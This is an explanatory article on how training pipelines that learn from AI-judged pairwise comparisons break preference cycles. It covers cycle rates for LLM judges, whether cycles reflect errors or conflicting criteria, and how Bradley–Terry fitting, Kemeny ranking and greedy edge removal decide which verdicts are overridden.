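# How the method used to break preference cycles shapes what a trained model learns to value

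## What is a preference cycle, and where does training have to break it?

A preference cycle is a loop of wins in which response A beats response B, B beats C, and C beats A. Such loops arise when developers train a language model on comparisons, which are judgments about which of two answers to the same request is better. Comparisons are a popular training signal because many requests have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it cannot check a travel plan or a letter of condolence in the same way. People recognise a good answer far more easily than they can spell out in advance what makes it good. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for learning from feedback at all.

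Most training methods, however, assign each response a single score. Scores rank the responses, and no ranking can agree with every comparison in a cycle. The training procedure therefore has to override at least one of the comparisons, whether or not its developers chose which.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a prompt asks for a three-day itinerary in Lisbon. The model being trained answers it several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a training run in which each step used 128 prompts and sampled 16 responses to each.

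Next a judge, which can be a person or a language model, compares the responses two at a time and picks the better one. In runs of this kind the judge is usually a second language model, because human verdicts cost too much at this volume. A group of n responses contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses need 6 comparisons and sixteen need 120. Model judges also tend to favour a response because it appears first or second, so many pipelines run each comparison in both orders. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), for instance, every pair goes to the judge twice.

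Now draw the responses as points, and for every pair draw an arrow from the winner to the loser. The resulting graph is a tournament, as in a round-robin competition where everybody plays everybody. A preference cycle is a path along the arrows that returns to its starting point. (Some judges may also declare a tie, in which case Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, leave the arrow out.)

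In the last step, the optimiser, the algorithm that changes the model's weights, uses a single reward for each response rather than pairwise preferences. Many current pipelines turn this reward into a group-relative advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly.

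So six verdicts have to become four numbers, or 120 verdicts sixteen.

### Four responses and six verdicts

*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a small matrix of log-odds, in which each entry is the logarithm of the ratio between two items' vote shares. The largest printed entry, 25, corresponds to odds of about seventy billion to one. Dividing every entry by ten preserves each winner and the ratios between the log-odds, and brings the vote shares into a range that a real judge might produce.

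| Pair | With strengths | Bare verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 82% of the votes | A beats B |
| A and C | C wins 92% | C beats A |
| A and D | A wins 69% | A beats D |
| B and C | B wins 62% | B beats C |
| B and D | B wins 55% | B beats D |
| C and D | D wins 65% | D beats C |

The middle column shows comparison strength, meaning how decisively one response beats another. The right-hand column shows only which response won. A judge asked once per pair to pick a winner provides only the information in the right-hand column.

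Response C is unusual because it beats A with 92% of the votes but loses narrowly to both B (38 to 62) and D (35 to 65). Recording only the winner of each comparison hides this pattern, so C's large win over A looks the same as B's near-tie with D.

The arrows contain three loops. In the first, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In the second, A beats D, D beats C, and C beats A. In the third, which includes all four responses, A beats B, B beats D, D beats C, and C beats A. All three loops include C's win over A, which is also the most lopsided result in the table. Voting theorists call a response that beats every other one head to head a Condorcet winner. This group has none, because A loses to C, B loses to A, C loses to B and D, and D loses to A and B.

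These percentages cannot all come from voters who each have a fixed ranking of the four responses. A voter with a ranking can agree with at most two of the three arrows in the loop A, B, C, so the three winning shares among such voters can add up to at most 200%. Here they add up to 236%. At least some of the votes must come from someone who judges each pair afresh, as a language model does when its input contains only the two responses being compared.

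To get the preference strengths in the middle column, developers have to collect more than a single win-or-loss label for each pair. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, queried their judge five times per comparison and averaged the results. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* instead gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. Some developers discard the strengths they have collected. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments deliberately reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before training, because their developers regard the rest as noise.

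### Why no scores can agree with a loop

No set of scores can agree with the first loop. A's score would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's, so A's score would exceed itself. This holds for any scale and any method of producing the scores.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair is tied, scores that always rank the majority's choice higher exist if and only if the comparisons contain no cycle. The result does not require a bigger majority to produce a bigger gap in scores, so it covers every possible reward model.

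The converse also has a short proof. If there is no loop, we can start at any response and move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. The walk can never revisit a response, since that would close a loop, so it must end at a response that nothing beats. We put that response first, remove it, and repeat with the rest. Positions in the resulting list can serve as scores.

Longer loops bring no new difficulty, because in a full tournament every one of them contains a loop of three. In the four-step loop above, A and D are not neighbours, but the judge compared them as well. A won, so A, D and C form a loop of three in which A beats D, D beats C, and C beats A. If D had won, A, B and D would have formed one instead.

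A preference cycle can exist even when there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other. A missing Condorcet winner does guarantee a cycle, because if every response loses to another, the walk just described never stops. Liu, Long and colleagues construct a case in which three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the votes. Because a cycle may involve only the weaker responses, Zhang, Yu and colleagues count cycles and missing Condorcet winners separately. A cycle among weaker responses still matters for training because the group-relative advantage assigns a number to every response in the group.

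### Where training breaks the loop

In many pipelines, developers first fit a reward model to the collected comparisons, and the optimiser then uses the model's scores instead of the comparisons themselves. The reward model is a network that reads a single response and outputs a score. Developers usually fit it using the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that response y beats response z to σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the score and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Fitting minimises the sum of log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) over all recorded comparisons. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, so when comparisons form a cycle, these pushes work against each other.

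Condorcet's own example, which Liu, Long and colleagues retell, shows this outcome clearly. One third of a population ranks three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another third in the order 2, 3, 1, and the last third in the order 3, 1, 2. Response 1 then beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each with two thirds of the votes. By symmetry, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts an even split in every contest, even though each one went two to one. The training log shows no error, only a loss that is a little higher than it might have been.

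When the cycle is less symmetrical, the loss still ranks the responses by a definite rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that with unlimited comparisons and a score that can be set independently for each response, the fitted scores order the responses by their average share of votes against the others, known as the Borda score. If the developers first reduce the votes to majority labels, that preprocessing step changes the voting rule, and the order follows the number of contests each response wins, known as the Copeland score.

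Other pipelines skip the reward model and compute the reward directly from the fresh comparisons. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, define the score of a response in a full round-robin as its win rate:

Score(i) = (number of responses that i beats) / (N − 1)

where N is the size of the group. Their judge does produce a graded score for each side, but the formula registers only which score was higher. On a bare loop of three, every response has one win from two contests, so the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* contains a variant that keeps the grades: the reward is the average of a response's scores over all 2(n − 1) comparisons in which it takes part. Averaging yields a number for each response whatever the arrows look like, and that is why a developer can use it for months without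 learning that any loops were there.

Training can also miss cycles when it doesn't compare every pair of responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes arranging the 16 responses to each prompt in a ring and comparing each one only with the next, because comparing all 120 pairs would take too much compute. This takes 16 comparisons, and each response's basic reward is its average score from its two matches. These comparisons can reveal a cycle only if every response beats the next one around the ring, or every response loses to it, so any shorter cycle goes undetected. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a later run with a similar recipe that went back to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal, and kept the earlier method of combining the scores.

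Zhang, Chen and colleagues use a knockout tournament to reduce the number of comparisons. The loser of each match drops out, and responses are ranked by how long they survive. They found plain knockouts very sensitive to the draw, since two strong responses may meet in the first round. To reduce this sensitivity, they seed the bracket by first comparing each response with a single reference answer. Most pairs are still never compared, so no result from those pairs can contradict the final ranking.

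Liu, Zhang and colleagues break cycles explicitly. They build the tournament, use a fast greedy procedure to put the responses in order, and delete the arrows that contradict that order. A response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows, and the pipeline then computes the group-relative advantage as before. For groups of up to eight responses, the deletion takes less than a millisecond, while the judge takes several seconds. Because the deletion is an explicit step in the code, one can ask which verdicts it discards.

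Filtering the data can have the same effect without any mention of cycles. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, whose method is otherwise built to tolerate loops, train only on the response pairs with the largest gaps in their estimated training signal, and they liken this to dropping pairs on which the judge was unsure. If a simple filter of that sort is applied to the four responses above, discarding any contest won with less than 60% of the votes removes only B against D and leaves both triangles intact. A 66% threshold removes three contests, which eliminates every loop. The person who sets the threshold therefore decides whether the data contain a cycle, though they are probably thinking about label quality.

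### Mistake or disagreement

What a developer ought to do with a loop depends on what the loop is, and the literature divides here.

A preference cycle can be read as an error in the judge's verdicts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume that the responses have a true order and that each verdict independently matches it with some probability above one half. A cycle then means that at least one verdict is wrong, and removing the mistaken verdicts repairs the data. They concede that responses may excel on different dimensions, such as accuracy and creativity, and that where this produces genuine cycles, their procedure may discard valid preferences.

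On the other reading, the cycle accurately reflects disagreement. Each of Condorcet's three groups has a consistent ranking and has made no mistake, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. Halpern and colleagues take this view of conflicting annotators, and they object to pipelines that treat such conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Zhang, Yu and colleagues name two sources of cycles, inconsistent judging on a single criterion and the merging of several criteria into one verdict, and the second can occur with only one judge. If one itinerary is the cheapest, another the most detailed and a third the most relaxed, a judge who lets a different quality decide each comparison can produce a cycle without misreading any of them.

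A tournament of bare verdicts does not distinguish the two cases, because a careless slip and a two-thirds majority leave the same arrow.

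## How often do AI judges produce cycles, and are the cycles errors?

Published cycle rates for AI judges range from under 1% to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers count cycles, so interpreting a rate requires knowing the study's design.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues made the measurement closest to a training run. They tested judges on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that supplies one preferred and three rejected responses to each prompt. Each judge compared all six pairs of responses, and a sample counted as cyclic if any loop appeared. GPT-5.2 produced loops in 5.0% of samples and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 8.2%. They give 5 to 9% as the range for current judges.

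*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested how often a judge's preferences among three language models' answers to the same request formed a cycle. The requests came from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, cycles occurred on 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles occurred on 21 to 23% of instructions, regardless of the difference in quality. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

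Cycles are more common in larger sets. Liu, Chen and Yan sorted 63 systems by ability into nine cohorts of seven, and pooled each judge's results over blocks of five questions from the Arena-Hard benchmark. Of the 3,600 profiles this produced, 34.7% contained a cycle, and the share ranged from 22% to 41% across cohorts. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compared seven models' answers to each question, reports the highest figures, 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max and 81.51% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

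| Source | What the rate counts | Measured | If a coin decided every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Sets of three that form a loop | 4–8% | 25% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Sets of three that form a loop | 5–15% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Triples that form a loop, among eight summaries | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | Sets of four with any loop | 5–9% | 62.5% |
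| Liu, Chen and Yan | Sets of seven with any loop | 22–41% | 99.8% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Sets of eight with any loop | 33–67% | over 99.9% |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Max | Responses caught in a loop, in sets of seven | 68% | over 99% |

The last column gives the baseline for random choices. With four responses, each of the six pairs can go either way, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible tournaments. Of these, 4! = 24 match a ranking, and the other 40 (62.5%) contain a cycle. Nearly all the judges do far better than chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo is the clearest exception, since random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

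### Why the rates are not comparable

Set size alone explains a good part of the spread in cycle rates. If a judge makes independent mistakes on 2% of pairs, whatever the set size, cycles appear in about 6% of sets of four, 26% of sets of seven and 34% of sets of eight.

The reported rate of cycles depends just as much on the unit being counted. In Gupta and Kumar's data, Llama-3.1-70B made loops in 0.8% of triples when judging coherence, yet a third of the documents contained at least one loop. Each document has eight summaries, which form 56 triples, so a document counts as having a loop even if only one of its 56 triples does. Yu and colleagues count responses instead of prompts. They count a response if it belongs to a group of three or more in which a chain of preferences leads from any member to any other, so one long loop can include all seven responses to a prompt.

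Ties can raise or lower the cycle rate, depending on how they are handled. Liu, Zhang and colleagues draw no arrow between tied responses, so a tie can only remove cycles. Yu and colleagues ask about each pair in both orders and draw a two-way arrow when the answers conflict. If A beats B, B beats C, and the verdict on A and C changes with the order, all three responses count as part of a cycle. When they also allowed their judge to declare ties, Qwen2.5-Max's average rate rose from 68% to 77%.

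Repeated votes generally lower the rate of cycles. Xu and colleagues queried their judge twice in each order and averaged the results. For GPT-4-Turbo, showing both orders produced 17 to 44% fewer cycles than showing one order at random. Individual instructions produced many cycles, but none remained among the 20 models compared after the researchers averaged over all the instructions.

### The argument that cycles are errors

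Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume that there is a true order and that verdicts are independent, each correct with probability p > 1/2. Under these assumptions, a wrong arrow tends to belong to more cycles than a correct one, which makes it possible to find the wrong arrows.

If a judge wrongly picks the worse of two responses, each response between them in the true order closes a loop of three when the judge gets both of its comparisons right, which has probability p². The better response then beats the middle one, the middle one beats the worse, and the worse beats the better. If the judge correctly picks the better response, a response in between closes a loop only when both of its comparisons are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². A response ranked above or below both closes a loop with probability p(1 − p) in either case.

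The paper compares a wrong arrow that spans nearly the whole order with an upper bound for right arrows and gets a ratio of about p/(1 − p), which is 4 when p is 0.8 and 9 when p is 0.9.

Under the same probabilities, an arrow between two neighbours in the true order of n responses belongs to (n − 2)p(1 − p) loops of three on average, whether the arrow is right or wrong, because no other response ranks between them. Counting loops therefore cannot expose a mistake about two responses of nearly equal quality, and a judge is most likely to make mistakes on such pairs.

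The paper tests this argument on simulated tournaments of 8 to 12 responses. Each simulation drew a random true order, flipped each verdict with a probability between 10% and 30%, and ran the paper's greedy edge-removal procedure on the result. Over 25 settings with 1,000 trials each, 85.2% of the removed arrows were errors, compared with 20.1% for arrows picked at random. The share was 91.6% with twelve responses and 76.3% with eight. Elsewhere, the same appendix puts the share at only 50 to 70%.

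The simulations did not include groups smaller than eight, which provide less evidence for identifying errors. In a cycle of three with no other comparisons, the verdicts are interchangeable, so no procedure can identify the wrong one. If each verdict has an 80% chance of being correct before the cycle is observed (p = 0.8), each verdict in the cycle has a 40% chance of being wrong, so removing any one of them is more likely to discard a correct verdict than an error.

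The bigger limitation is that the simulation has a true order and independent errors built in, so only flipped verdicts can produce loops. The 85.2% measures how well the procedure finds errors under those conditions. It is not evidence that errors cause a real judge's loops.

### Checking the model against real judges

With the prompt used in the paper's main experiments, Qwen3-32B picked the preferred response 85.7% of the time and produced cycles in 6.7% of samples. By a rough estimate, about 34% of four-response samples would contain a cycle if the other 14.3% of verdicts were independent errors. Accounting for ties, which leave roughly 8% of pairs without a winner, lowers the estimate to about 28%, or to about 15% if the accuracy score counts ties as misses. All three estimates are well above the measured 6.7%. Independent errors on only 2 to 3% of pairs would produce that rate.

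There are two likely reasons for the gap. The judge's mistakes may be consistent with one another, as they would be if it always preferred the longer answer. Such a judge can often be wrong without ever producing a loop, so removing loops would leave its mistakes in place. Or the mistakes may be concentrated in a few hard samples where the judge is close to guessing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues allow for both. They define p as freedom from random fluctuation, which is not the same as accuracy, and they concede that real error rates vary with the difficulty of the request. But then the 10 to 30% rate in their simulation looks much too high for random errors alone.

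Better evidence that cycles are errors comes from comparing AI judges' rankings with human ones. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, compared 20 models on 80 questions, each in five wordings, which gave 400 tournaments per judge. For both judges they tried, tournaments with more short cycles produced rankings further from the public Arena leaderboard, which is based on human votes. Dropping the most cyclic tournaments also brought the rankings closer to the leaderboard on average. With GPT-5 as judge, the distance fell from 0.068 to 0.056, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for reversed ones. The gain was uneven, though, and on humanities questions the distance rose from 0.044 to 0.061.

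A cyclic tournament can also be uninformative without containing mistakes. If all 20 models answer a question about equally well, comparing their answers will produce many cycles and little evidence about which model is better.

Gupta and Kumar repaired the cycles instead of dropping the tournaments. They ranked the eight systems in the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts, then compared the result with a human ranking. Compared with ranking by simple win rates, this method increased agreement with the human ranking for one judge, reduced it for another and left it unchanged for two. Each change came from one pair of systems swapping places, so the test was too small to settle much.

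### Cycles without a mistaken verdict

Yu and colleagues work out a case in which a judge gets every comparison right and still produces a loop. It has three responses to an open-ended question and three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | A | B | C |
| Vividness | C | A | B |
| Richness | B | C | A |

Suppose the judge compares responses on rigour, vividness and richness, and prefers whichever is better on at least two. A beats B on rigour and vividness. B beats C on rigour and richness. C beats A on vividness and richness. These preferences form a cycle even though the judge applied its rule correctly each time.

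Now let each row stand for a voter who cares only about that criterion. This is Condorcet's example again, known as the Condorcet paradox, with each contest ending two to one. There is no true order that the verdicts got wrong, and deleting any one arrow overrules two of the three voters.

Judge prompts often include several criteria. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe cycles as a sign of error in "single-dimension evaluations", but the prompt in their main experiments lists five criteria, with weights from 30% for factual accuracy down to 10% for handling ambiguity. If the judge added up points using these fixed weights, each response would have a total and cycles could not occur. The prompt requires only a final verdict, so nobody can check whether the judge does this. However, the weighted list is probably not the main cause of the cycles. A much shorter prompt, which names safety, helpfulness,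 accuracy and clarity in one sentence and gives no weights, produced cycles in 6.3% of samples, almost as many as the weighted prompt.

The profiles of Liu, Chen and Yan show the voting version in real data. Their judges' verdicts come from a quality score for each answer, and scores cannot form a cycle on a single question. The cycles appear only when the results of five questions are added together, so each question works like a voter with a consistent ranking. Noise may still contribute to some of these cycles, since changing one score can reverse a three-to-two result.

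The most useful evidence on loops within a single request comes from Xu and colleagues, who separated out the instructions on which the order of the answers did not affect the judge's preferences. GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer loops on these instructions but still produced some, so position bias is one cause but not the only one. Xu and colleagues suggest that when answers are close in quality, the judge's hidden criteria can work like rock-paper-scissors.

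In the published version of *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), human annotators also disagreed more often on the comparisons that the paper's filter had discarded as sources of cycles. They agreed with one another on 34.4% of these, against 52.6% of the comparisons that the filter kept. The paper attributes the lower agreement to inherently ambiguous pairs. Ambiguity is equally consistent with near-random verdicts and real conflicts between criteria, but it is evidence against the judge making mistakes on comparisons with an obvious answer.

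### Why more accurate prompts produced more cycles

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B four different judging prompts, and found that the more accurate ones produced more loops:

| What the prompt tells the judge | Accuracy | Samples with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh five criteria, prefer a clear winner | 85.7% | 6.7% |
| Look for differences in four briefly named qualities, prefer a clear winner | 84.2% | 6.3% |
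| Four criteria, find a winner whenever possible | 82.0% | 5.7% |
| The same four criteria, declare a tie if in doubt | 76.8% | 2.3% |

This is odd if loops are errors, because a judge that makes fewer errors should make fewer loops. The paper's explanation is that a loop needs all of its arrows, and every tie removes one. If a judge tied on a random 20% of pairs, only 0.8³, or about 51%, of triples would keep all three arrows. The last two prompts are the best comparison because they use the same criteria and differ mainly in what the judge should do when unsure. The cautious version produced less than half as many loops as the other.

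Ties may also explain the drop in accuracy. In the paper's pseudocode, accuracy is the number of correct picks divided by all comparisons, so a tie counts as a miss. But according to a figure caption, accuracy excludes ties. If the pseudocode is right, ties lower both numbers, and the link between them has little to do with how well the judge can tell good responses from bad.

A low cycle rate is a poor reason to trust a judge, because a judge that calls every pair a tie or always picks the longer answer has a cycle rate of zero.

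### How to tell error from disagreement

The most direct way to test whether cycles are errors is to repeat the same comparisons and take the majority verdict, which should remove most independent errors. If a judge is wrong at random on 10% of pairs, about 25% of four-response tournaments will contain a cycle. If the judge votes five times on each pair and the majority decides, the error rate falls below 1%, and only about 2.5% of tournaments should contain one. A cycle caused by conflicting criteria should remain and run in the same direction each time.

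The errors must be able to vary between repetitions. A model that always chooses its most likely next word will tend to repeat its first answer, including any mistakes, so the tester needs to add randomness, swap the order of the responses or reword the prompt. Gupta and Kumar asked about each pair three times, but used the answers to estimate confidence in each verdict.

A related experiment hints that some cycles persist when the order of the options is reversed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether models' choices between moral violations fit a ranking of moral principles, and presented each pair of situations in both orders. For Llama 4, the same three principles broke transitivity in both orders when the violations were most severe. At the next level of severity down, a different set of three principles broke transitivity in each order.

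Even a stable cycle might come from a repeated mistake, such as misreading a response the same way every time. To check for this, the tester can ask the judge for a separate verdict on each criterion. If the judge ranks the responses consistently on each of rigour, vividness and richness, and the cycle appears only in the overall verdict, the criteria conflict. If the cycle appears when the judge compares the responses on rigour alone, the judge is applying that criterion inconsistently.

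## What do Kemeny ranking and greedy edge removal keep, and what do they discard?

A training pipeline has to turn a cyclic tournament into rewards even if nobody knows why the judge produced the cycle. Kemeny ranking and greedy edge removal both put the responses in order and override every verdict that contradicts the order. Kemeny ranking chooses the order that minimizes either the number of overridden verdicts or their total comparison strength, and greedy edge removal is a faster, approximate method for the same goal. For the four responses introduced earlier, minimizing the number puts response C last, while minimizing the total strength puts it first.

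### Fewest verdicts or least strength

Kemeny ranking assigns a cost to every possible order. George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings*, define it as

cost = sum of q(j, i) over all pairs in which the order places i above j

where q(j, i) is the share of votes that j wins against i. Each pair therefore costs the share of votes that the order overrides, and the Kemeny ranking is the order with the lowest total. The table works this out for two orders of the four responses.

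| Pair | Votes for the winner | Cost under A, B, D, C | Cost under C, A, B, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, 82% | 18% | 18% |
| A and C | C, 92% | 92% | 8% |
| A and D | A, 69% | 31% | 31% |
| B and C | B, 62% | 38% | 62% |
| B and D | B, 55% | 45% | 45% |
| C and D | D, 65% | 35% | 65% |
| Total | | 259% | 229% |

No other order of the four has a lower Kemeny score than C, A, B, D. If we pick a pair at random and then pick one of its votes at random, the vote disagrees with this order 38% of the time, compared with 43% for A, B, D, C.

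When the judge gives only one verdict per pair, every share is 0 or 1, and the Kemeny ranking is the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts, known as the Slater ranking. Here it is A, B, D, C, which contradicts only C's win over A. No other order does as well, because that verdict is the only one that belongs to all three loops. The order C, A, B, D contradicts two verdicts, B's and D's wins over C.

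Computer scientists usually describe the same task as deleting arrows. A minimum feedback arc set is the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no loop. Finding this set is equivalent to finding the order with the fewest arrows pointing backwards, as *Faster FAST(Feedback Arc Set in Tournaments)* (2009) explains.

*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan), the source of the example, weights each contradicted pair by its log-odds rather than its vote share. C's win over A then has a weight of 2.5, while the wins of B and D over C have weights of 0.5 and 0.6. Overriding those two wins contradicts a total weight of 1.1, which is less than the 2.5 for overriding C's win, so C, A, B, D is again the best order. The two measures can also give different results, as in the group of eight responses below.

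### The error model behind the method

The usual argument for Kemeny ranking goes back to Condorcet, who assumed, as in the previous section's error model, that every verdict matches a true order with the same probability p, above one half. According to *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), he solved this model for two and three alternatives. The general solution took almost two centuries more. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) credits Condorcet with a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking. According to *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021), Young identified that ranking as the Kemeny ranking for any number of alternatives.

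The reasoning is short. Suppose the judge has cast M independent votes, of which d contradict a certain order. If that order is the true one, the probability of getting exactly these votes is

p^(M − d) × (1 − p)^d

Each additional contradicted vote replaces a factor p with the smaller factor 1 − p, so the order that contradicts the fewest votes makes the observed votes most probable. This order is called the maximum-likelihood estimate. It is the Kemeny ranking when every pair has the same number of votes, and the Slater ranking when every pair has a single vote.

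The most likely order may still be unlikely. For the six bare verdicts in the example, if p is 0.8 and all 24 orders are equally probable beforehand, A, B, D, C has only a 31% probability of being the true order. Response A has a 51% probability of being the best of the four, and C, which is last in that order, has a 13% probability of being the best.

The most likely order doesn't have to begin with the response most likely to be best, because a response can come first in many fairly likely orders without coming first in the most likely one. Young's article uses this point to argue for the Borda score, a response's average share of votes against the others. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) states more exactly that the Borda winner is the response most likely to be best when judgments are noisy enough, while the Kemeny ranking is the most likely order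 at every noise level.

The argument also depends on a constant error rate. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) states that all voters must be equally error-prone, and in Condorcet's model all pairs are also equally difficult. If that were true of the four responses, the winning shares would all be close to p, but they range from 55% to 92%. A developer can still defend the Kemeny ranking of such data as the order that overrides the fewest votes, but not as the most likely true order under Condorcet's model.

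### Small groups allow an exact answer

Finding the best order is NP-hard for both Kemeny and Slater, so no known method stays fast for every large group. A group of n responses has n! possible orders, which is 24 for four responses, 40,320 for eight and about 21 trillion for sixteen.

Dynamic programming avoids checking every possible order. It finds the best order for every subset of the responses, starting with the smallest subsets. Whichever response comes last in a larger subset's best order, the others must be in their own best order, which the program has already found. It therefore only has to try each response in last place. Sixteen responses have 65,536 subsets, which a computer handles easily.

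Liu, Chen and Yan timed this method at 57 microseconds for six items and 0.44 seconds for eighteen. A judge takes seconds to compare even a small group, so exact ranking adds little time at the group sizes common in training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite NP-hardness when they introduce their greedy shortcut, but their groups contain at most eight responses, which have only 256 subsets. Exact solvers are also easy to obtain, since the widely used network library igraph offers an exact method alongside the greedy one in its *feedback arc set* function.

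When votes are noisy, an exact Kemeny ranking fits the noise too. Liu, Chen and Yan simulated 5,120 sets of 14 items with known vote probabilities, drew a few votes per pair, and compared the exact Kemeny ranking of those votes with the ranking from a simplified model of them. The simplified model's ranking was closer to the best possible order in 68.6% of cases with 4 votes per pair, and in 85.7% with 64. The simulation favoured the simplified model, since the true probabilities followed it exactly. Even so, the exact ranking was much closer to the best possible order on average than the Borda or Copeland rankings.

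### How often strength changes the order

The simplified model describes each response by two numbers, x and y, and sets the log-odds that response i beats response j to

x(i) × y(j) − y(i) × x(j)

Mathematicians call a table of log-odds with this form rank-two. If every y equals 1, the expression reduces to x(i) − x(j), the Bradley–Terry model with one score per response. With a second number for each response, the model can also represent loops.

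For such data, Liu, Chen and Yan prove that a simple sort finds the exact Kemeny ranking under the log-odds measure. Their method, CloseSort, draws each response as an arrow from the origin to the point (x, y). It adds one more arrow to bring the sum to zero, sorts the arrows by angle, and starts the ranking just after the added arrow. In the example, A is (4, −3), B is (1, 3), C is (−3, −4) and D is (0, 2). They add up to (2, −2), so the extra arrow is (−2, 2). Going anticlockwise from there gives the ranking C, A, B, D.

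The same geometry gives the second-best order, here C, A, D, B. This order differs from the best one only in swapping B and D, which raises the overridden log-odds from 1.1 to 1.3. The places of B and D are therefore much less secure than C's place at the top.

The paper tested how often strengths matter, using 2,000 random rank-two tables for each of several sizes. For each table, it checked whether the order that contradicted the fewest verdicts was also the best order when strengths were counted.

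| Items | Cases in which the fewest-verdicts order was not the best by strength |
|---|---|
| 4 | 14.7% |
| 6 | 22.9% |
| 8 | 28.6% |
| 10 | 35.5% |
| 16 | 46.0% |
| 32 | 63.6% |

These are synthetic tables, and the percentages count any loss at all, however small. On the real judge profiles described in the previous section, the loss was tiny. Among the 1,249 profiles with a cycle, using strengths instead of bare verdicts to choose where the ranking starts improved the result by only 0.1% of the total strength. (The paper measures results as the strength an order agrees with minus the strength it contradicts.)

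But that comparison understates what strengths contribute. Both versions began with the same circular arrangement of the seven systems, which the researchers had computed from the strengths, so the comparison left strengths out only when choosing the starting point. Copeland ranking, which uses only verdicts and no strengths at any stage, did worse than CloseSort by 1.6% of the total strength on the cyclic profiles. Over all 3,600 profiles, most of which have no cycle, Copeland was slightly ahead. CloseSort is only approximate on real data, because real tables are not exactly rank-two.

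### Greedy edge removal, step by step

The greedy procedure in the pipeline of Liu, Zhang and colleagues comes from Eades, Lin and Smyth, in *A fast and effective heuristic for the feedback arc set problem*. It fills the ranking from both ends and looks only at the responses it has not placed yet:

1. If a response loses to none of the others, put it in the next free place at the front.
2. If a response beats none of the others, put it in the next free place at the back.
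3. If neither kind exists, take the response with the largest number of wins minus losses, put it in the next free place at the front, and discard its losses.

The procedure repeats these steps until every response has a place. In a tournament without loops, the first step always applies, so the procedure finds the correct order and discards nothing.

In the example, every response has at least one win and one loss, so the third step applies first. A and B tie for first place with two wins and one loss each, while C and D each have one win and two losses.

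If the procedure takes A, it discards C's win over A. B is then unbeaten among the remaining three, and once the procedure takes B, D is unbeaten. The result is the Slater ranking: A, B, D, C.

If it takes B instead, it discards A's win over B. The remaining three form a loop in which A beats D, D beats C, and C beats A. Each has one win and one loss, so there is a second tie, between all three.

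| First pick | Second pick | Final order | Discarded verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, without a tie | A, B, D, C | C over A |
| B | A | B, A, D, C | A over B, C over A |
| B | C | B, C, A, D | A over B, D over C |
| B | D | B, D, C, A | A over B, A over D |

From the same six verdicts, A can come first, second, third or last. Many programs settle a tie by taking whichever item comes first in the list. With the list A, B, C, D, such a program picks A and returns the Slater ranking. With the list D, C, B, A, it picks B and then D, and A ends up last. The list usually follows the order in which the model generated the responses, which has nothing to do with their quality.

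The greedy procedure meets such a tie whenever four responses form a full tournament that contains a loop. Of the 40 possible tournaments with a loop, 24 have the same shape as the example. The other 16 consist of a loop of three and a fourth response that either beats all three or loses to all three. Within the loop, each response has one win and one loss.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues state no rule for ties. A caption in their paper describes a simpler procedure than the main text does: sort all responses once by wins minus losses. In the example, this ties A with B and C with D. If both ties are broken badly, the ranking is B, A, C, D, which contradicts three of the six verdicts.

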